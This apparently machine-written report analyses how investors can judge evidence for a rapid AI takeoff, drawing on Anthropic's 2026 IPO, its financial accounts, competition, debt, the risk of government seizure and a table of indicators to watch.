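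If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, the interest rate is always one percentage point above the growth rate, so shares cost 100 times their yearly payout whether the economy grows at 1.5% or 5%. If γ is 2, shares cost 40 times their yearly payout at 1.5% growth and about 17 times at 5%. Chow and colleagues conclude that good news about AI could raise or lower share prices.

An individual company can do much better if its profits grow faster than the economy, but whether they do depends on competition. Halperin told Roytburg that rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave their industry "kind of like Uber and Lyft", making money but much less than Google or Apple. The buyers of AI would then keep most of the gains.

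Share prices are a particularly poor measure of extinction risk, because an investor choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain can ignore it. Both shares would be worthless. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) makes this point about people who buy into a company whose founders warn of disaster. They profit if the fears are exaggerated, and nothing will matter anyway if the fears are right. Extinction risk could raise interest rates, however, because it should affect how much people save in total. A catastrophe that people survived, such as a major cyberattack, could hurt some companies more than others.

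One day's share price can reveal very little. In September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in a post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI. When markets reopened, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which relies much more on OpenAI, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that traders sell Nvidia shares to buy riskier AI ones. Huang also had a financial interest in the claim, and OpenAI had already announced the model, so his post gave investors little new information.

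Investors could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic on a stock exchange until 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest IPO in history. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

The 17% gain is weak evidence about AGI. It is measured from the price that Anthropic and its banks set the day before, and someone who bought at the opening price was down 13% by the close. Some buyers may simply have feared missing out, according to an analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The newspaper also cites an estimate that index funds, which buy automatically, will take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

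Valuations from the weeks before the sale are more informative. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, then to $1.3 trillion or less after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November. METR published its report the same day. Investors may have doubted the report, concluded that faster progress would not mean higher profits, or been thinking mainly about the company's finances and the falling market.

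Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may have to issue to employees and others. Investors could justify the lower figure if they saw a 10% chance that the company would be worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance that it would be worth about $330 billion. They could also justify it if they thought $2 trillion and $600 billion equally likely. Only the first set of odds would be a bet on something like a takeoff, but both are consistent with the same share price.

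## How investors and analysts can use the evidence

The same share price can be consistent with very different odds of a rapid takeoff, so investors have to decide which outcomes they are paying for. Most evidence about a takeoff concerns how quickly AI is improving, but investors' returns also depend on what AI companies pay for computing power, how much of the gain from AI they keep and what governments do. Company accounts and contracts are often better evidence on those points than any forecast of AGI.

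### Five checks on a claim

An analyst who comes across a new claim about a takeoff can work through five steps:

1. Restate the claim with a date and a result that would prove it wrong.
2. Find which step it asserts in the chain from automated research to asset prices.
3. Check who gains if people believe it.
4. Weigh the evidence for that step alone.
5. Ask whether any decision would change if the claim were true.

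In September, for example, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced that GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI. Roytburg reports that in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he didn't mention that test in September. The analyst therefore has to supply a definition. If AGI means matching skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks, the claim implies that AI can do AI research, which is the first step in the chain. Under Huang's March definition, it doesn't imply that. Under either definition, the claim doesn't imply that progress will accelerate or that Nvidia will earn more.

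Huang's company had sold the chips used to train Astra. That conflict of interest makes his announcement weaker evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. By Fortune's count, Huang had also declared AGI twice before, so a third declaration should hardly change anyone's estimate.

Some of the evidence against Huang's claim was weak too. Basil Halperin had to supervise GPT-5.6 for three hours after asking it to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify, but that was only one task, and it tested an older model. The announcement also gave Nvidia shareholders little reason to act. The company's quarterly revenue had already doubled in a year to $96 billion, and its future sales depend on how many chips customers buy, not on whether people call the models AGI.

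Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. In *‘We could hit a wall’*, Milmo quotes the chief executives of two companies that benefit from the AI boom. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai saw "elements of irrationality" in it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called many parts of AI "kind of bubbly".

A prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, helps to sell those shares. But American companies can be sued for leaving out important risks, so they tend to list everything. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that recursive self-improvement is among the risks. Anthropic warns that its models could pass flaws on to their successors, and that new models might arrive faster than it can test them. Because companies tend to list every risk, this warning is weak evidence that self-improvement is close.

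Anthropic's strategy is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors who buy the shares are therefore paying for an attempt at the first two steps of the chain, even if they think a takeoff is unlikely.

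### A valuation with three outcomes

The last of the five checks needs numbers. Suppose an investor expects one of three outcomes for an AI investment over the next five years. The figures are invented, and the values are adjusted for inflation.

| Outcome | Probability | Value of each dollar invested | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 20% | $3.00 | $0.60 |
| Steady progress | 50% | $1.30 | $0.65 |
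| Disappointment | 30% | $0.40 | $0.12 |
| Total | 100% | | $1.37 |

The expected value is 1.37 times the investment. At late November's yields, an inflation-linked government bond would return about 1.14 times the investment over the same period, with almost no risk. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | 1.37 |
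| 10 points move from takeoff to disappointment | 1.11 |
| All 20 points move from takeoff to disappointment | 0.85 |
| A takeoff pays 1.5 times instead of 3 | 1.07 |
| Shareholders get nothing in a takeoff | 0.77 |

In this example, the investment's value depends more on who captures the gains than on the probability of a takeoff. The investment would be worth 0.85 times its cost if the investor ruled out a takeoff, but only 0.77 times if a takeoff still had a 20% chance and paid shareholders nothing.

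The example also shows which questions are worth more work. Suppose a takeoff would pay shareholders three times their investment, and any reduction in its probability is added to the probability of disappointment. The investment then beats the bond whenever the chance of a takeoff is above about 11%, so an analyst who is sure the chance is between 15% and 35% doesn't need to narrow it down. But if she keeps the chance at 20% and doesn't know whether a takeoff would pay three times the investment or one and a half times, she can't tell whether the investment beats the bond, because a takeoff would have to pay more than about 1.8 times the investment.

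She can't work out how much to invest from expected value alone. In the first table she has a 30% chance of losing 60% of her money, which may be more than she can afford. If a dollar would be worth half as much to her after a takeoff, the threefold payoff counts as only 1.5 and the expected value falls to 1.07.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Outcomes without a takeoff make up 80% of the example. Anthropic's prospectus contains the first detailed public accounts of a leading company that sells little besides AI. The figures below come from the version filed on 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). First-quarter revenue and operating result are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

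| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –13% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and certain charitable charges. Anthropic had more revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, for which Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives a figure of $4.59 billion.

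Headlines about Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over nine months are misleading because most of the loss wasn't money the company spent. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of it to convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors can exchange these notes for shares, so the notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss.

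The slower growth is more important. In the spring Todd suggested watching whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow towards OpenAI's three- or fourfold. Growth of 47% in the third quarter equals about 4.6-fold a year, much closer to OpenAI's rate. But one quarter is weak evidence, and Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again.

Computing power is Anthropic's largest cost. It took about 58% of revenue in the third quarter. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the share at 55% for the first half of the year. Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on computing power it rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

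Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one set of agreements, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

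Published totals range from $417 billion to $895 billion, partly because some include agreements that Anthropic can cancel or whose cost depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver. An analyst should check whether a figure includes such agreements before comparing it with revenue.

Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay these bills, but it doesn't need a takeoff. About $447.5 billion of the commitments is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. For computing costs to stay at 58% of revenue, revenue would have to average about $180 billion a year, which is 2.7 times the third-quarter pace. At 47% growth a quarter, Anthropic would reach that level in about eight months.

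If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could cover the gap between revenue and its committed costs for about four years, on rough figures. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its November share sale raised another $92 billion before fees, based on the final share count announced in Anthropic (2026), and it planned to raise $26 billion more from a private sale.

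Investors have also paid a price that assumes growth. To return 10% a year for five years on its first-day value of $1.8 trillion, Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.9 trillion. If investors then valued it at 25 times its yearly profit, and profit was a quarter of revenue, it would need about $460 billion of revenue a year. Revenue would have to grow 47% a year for five years, which is as much each year as it grew in the third quarter alone. Continued steady progress could be enough to achieve this, but Anthropic could only keep a profit margin that high if rivals didn't force prices down too far.

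### Spending, debt and bubble warnings

Spending across the industry is harder to justify from current revenue. According to Milmo's January article, Morgan Stanley estimated that companies would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres by 2028. Just to recover that sum over five years, they would need $580 billion a year after running costs. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, and OpenAI told investors in October that its own had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers. The comparison is incomplete because many of these data centres also run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services.

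David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees. He points out that oil and gas extraction costs about $600 billion a year, and thinks AI can repay the spending by changing advertising, search and software. An investor who agrees with Cahn should treat steady progress as a disappointment, at least for the companies that build data centres.

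Debt increases shareholders' losses if AI falls short of expectations. Morgan Stanley expected the largest technology companies to pay for about half of the data centres from their own cash flow, with much of the rest depending on borrowing. Suppose a builder owns $10 billion of data centres and owes $8 billion. If the data centres lose 20% of their value, the shareholders lose everything. Shareholders in a company with no debt would lose only 20%, so an investor can't assume the same loss for every AI share.

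Even in a takeoff, lenders get back only what they lent, plus interest. Someone who lends to a heavily indebted builder therefore takes on much of the risk that AI disappoints but gains little if it exceeds expectations.

Official warnings mostly concern share prices and debt. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned of "the risk of a sharp correction" in American and British markets, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said valuations were heading towards dotcom-bubble levels. The IMF has also described a possible "triple whammy", which Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* explains as a combination of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

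These losses would probably happen at the same time, because the companies are closely linked. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. An investor who owns shares in all three is less diversified than she may think.

Such warnings don't help predict timing, and they are little evidence for or against a takeoff. Shares can crash while AI keeps improving, if it improves more slowly than buyers assumed. Yoshua Bengio thinks progress will probably continue, but he told Milmo that an unforeseen technical obstacle could cause a real financial crash, because many investors expect advances to continue at their present pace.

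WGCU reports that the Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and 19 November. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes an autumn sell-off in AI shares to doubts about debt-funded spending and to higher borrowing costs. Investors could have sold for these reasons without changing their views of the technology.

### Takeoffs that don't pay shareholders

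AI companies could bring about a takeoff and still earn little from it. Competition is already pushing prices down. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, but its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion.

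Buyers still pay extra for the best models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Its profits therefore depend on staying ahead, and Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind.

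A takeoff could make that lead more valuable or erase it. If every company progressed twice as fast, a four-month lead would represent twice as much capability as before. But if rivals could copy the methods behind the acceleration, customers might soon have several extremely capable models to choose from at low prices.

Governments could also take control. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes how this might happen cheaply. The American government can take private property if it pays fair compensation. It would have to pay at least $102 million for a controlling 51% of the shares in an ordinary company worth $200 million.

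Anthropic separates control from ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust chooses most of the board through a special class of shares, while the founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' share carries any claim on profits. Porcaro argues that the government could seize these shares alone and pay far less than the company is worth. Other shareholders would keep their stakes but might have a weak case for compensation if the government cared little about profit.

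Porcaro acknowledges that this approach is novel and courts might reject it. But Anthropic's relations with the government are already poor. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a legal fight that began after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk. In September an appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

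Even without government intervention, Anthropic could lawfully give up some profit in a takeoff. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

A deliberate slowdown would delay revenue, while many payments for chips and data centres would still be due. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. That could help shareholders a little, since each model would sell for longer before a better one replaced it. Governments may also impose a slowdown. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Hürriyet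 Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) says some investors expect tougher rules from a Democratic-led Congress next year.

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but a catastrophe affects the choice between shares only if people survive it. The prospectus warns that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would leave the company and its shareholders exposed to the claims.

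An investor can replace the single takeoff payoff in the example with several. Suppose that in a quarter of takeoffs her company keeps a large lead and pays eight times her investment, in half of them competition limits the payoff to 1.5 times, and in the remaining quarter she gets nothing. The average payoff is 2.75 times her investment, close to the original 3. But almost three quarters of that average comes from the cases where her company keeps its lead, which have only a 5% chance overall. She should therefore spend much of her time studying whether this company would keep its lead, which she can't judge from evidence about AI progress in general.

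### What investors have done

Investors' trades can be better evidence than their statements, but most trades have several possible explanations. Brad Gerstner runs Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic. WGCU reports that three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, he told a conference that the offering was one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. He also said Altimeter had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure. The reduction could mean that he expects AI profits to move from chip suppliers to companies that sell AI to customers, or simply that he thought infrastructure shares had become too expensive. Gerstner gains if other people buy Anthropic, so the reduction is better evidence of his views than his praise for the offering.

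Anthropic's seven founders sold some of their shares in the offering. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion at the offer price. The Paypers values the founders' combined stake at roughly $150 billion, so they sold at most a little over 1% of it. People with nearly all their wealth in one company have good reason to sell that much, whatever they expect from AI.

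Sales by other insiders are similarly hard to interpret. Shortly before Huang's September announcement, the Nvidia director Mark Stevens filed to sell up to $1 billion of his shares. Without knowing how many shares Stevens kept, an analyst can't tell whether he doubted Nvidia's future or was just diversifying.

The planned buyers in Anthropic's private share sale included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Their purchases are weak evidence about a takeoff, because suppliers can gain from investing in a customer even if its shares do badly. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. If the chip maker earns $500 million of profit on those sales that it would not otherwise have made, it has in effect bought the shares at half price.

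An analyst cannot tell from any of these trades how likely the investor thinks a takeoff is. The trades would be more useful if the investor also stated how they expect the gains to be shared, because the analyst could then compare that view with the investor's later holdings.

### Fast progress without an explosion

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people spend too much time arguing about an intelligence explosion. He argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even if its progress never speeds up. He points out that nobody counts AI's recent leap in mathematics as an explosion.

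Smith also doubts that slowing AI would help much if an explosion is possible. Halving the rate of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks a few extra years would be of little use to people who expect a catastrophe, and that a complete halt is impossible. For an investor, though, a two-year delay can determine whether a company repays its debts, even if the final outcome is the same.

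Smith's argument about the economy is more directly useful. He thinks businesses adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. Productivity in the work it's used for then rises quickly for a while and levels off. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines that found this pattern. If AI follows it, steady improvement would produce sudden changes in one industry after another, as AI becomes worth adopting in each. An investor in an accounting software company needs to know when AI will be good enough at accounting, which could happen years before anyone agrees that a takeoff has begun.

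If Smith is right, steady progress would have a higher payoff in the three-outcome example, or at least a wider range of possible payoffs. Who keeps the gains would also matter more than where the line falls between steady progress and takeoff.

Smith may be too confident that steady progress will continue. If Garicano and Imas are right about the rising cost of AI progress, keeping it steady requires growing investment. If share prices fell and investors lost patience and cut funding, progress could slow too. A self-sustaining loop of AI improvement would depend less on investors' willingness to keep funding it, so the argument about an explosion still matters to anyone who thinks the funding could run out.

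### Indicators to watch

The table lists results that would make a takeoff look more or less likely. Its thresholds are judgements, and someone with a different view of takeoff could reasonably set them differently.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Would raise the probability of a takeoff | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index | Rising about 14 points a year | A rise of more than 20 points in the next year | A rise of less than 10 points |
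| Pace of progress at AI companies, compared with earlier years | About twice as fast at Anthropic | Anthropic's figure keeps climbing and a second company reaches two | Anthropic's figure falls below 1.3 |
| OpenAI agents' success on real research tasks of two to four hours | 46% in October 2026 | 80% within a year, on tasks of similar difficulty | Still about 50% after a year |
| Price of renting AI chips | Up 30% in four months in early 2026 | Keeps rising for a year while supply grows | Returns to falling about 30% a year |
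| Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth | 47% in the third quarter | Back to about 80%, or tenfold a year | Below 35%, or about threefold a year |

The first three rows give evidence on whether AI is automating research and speeding it up. The last two give less direct evidence, because they measure how much people will pay for AI's work.

Todd explains that chip prices belong on the list because companies would bid much more for chips if AI could fully replace remote office workers. In the spring, one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. He thinks full replacement could move the rental price towards a typical American white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. Rental prices had fallen by about 30% a year until early 2026, as newer chips became more efficient, so their later rise was unusual.

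Higher prices could also come from a shortage of chips or strong demand for ordinary AI products. Anthropic's complaint about the cost of short-term computing power shows that demand was still high in the third quarter, but it doesn't show why. An analyst should give more weight to a price rise that continues while chip makers deliver far more chips, because a shortage is then a less likely explanation.

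Revenue also has to be interpreted carefully, because Anthropic's could grow faster if it took customers from OpenAI, even if AI had not become more useful. Price cuts could also slow its revenue growth while customers use far more AI. Comparing the two companies' combined revenue with the amount of text their models process would help to distinguish these cases.
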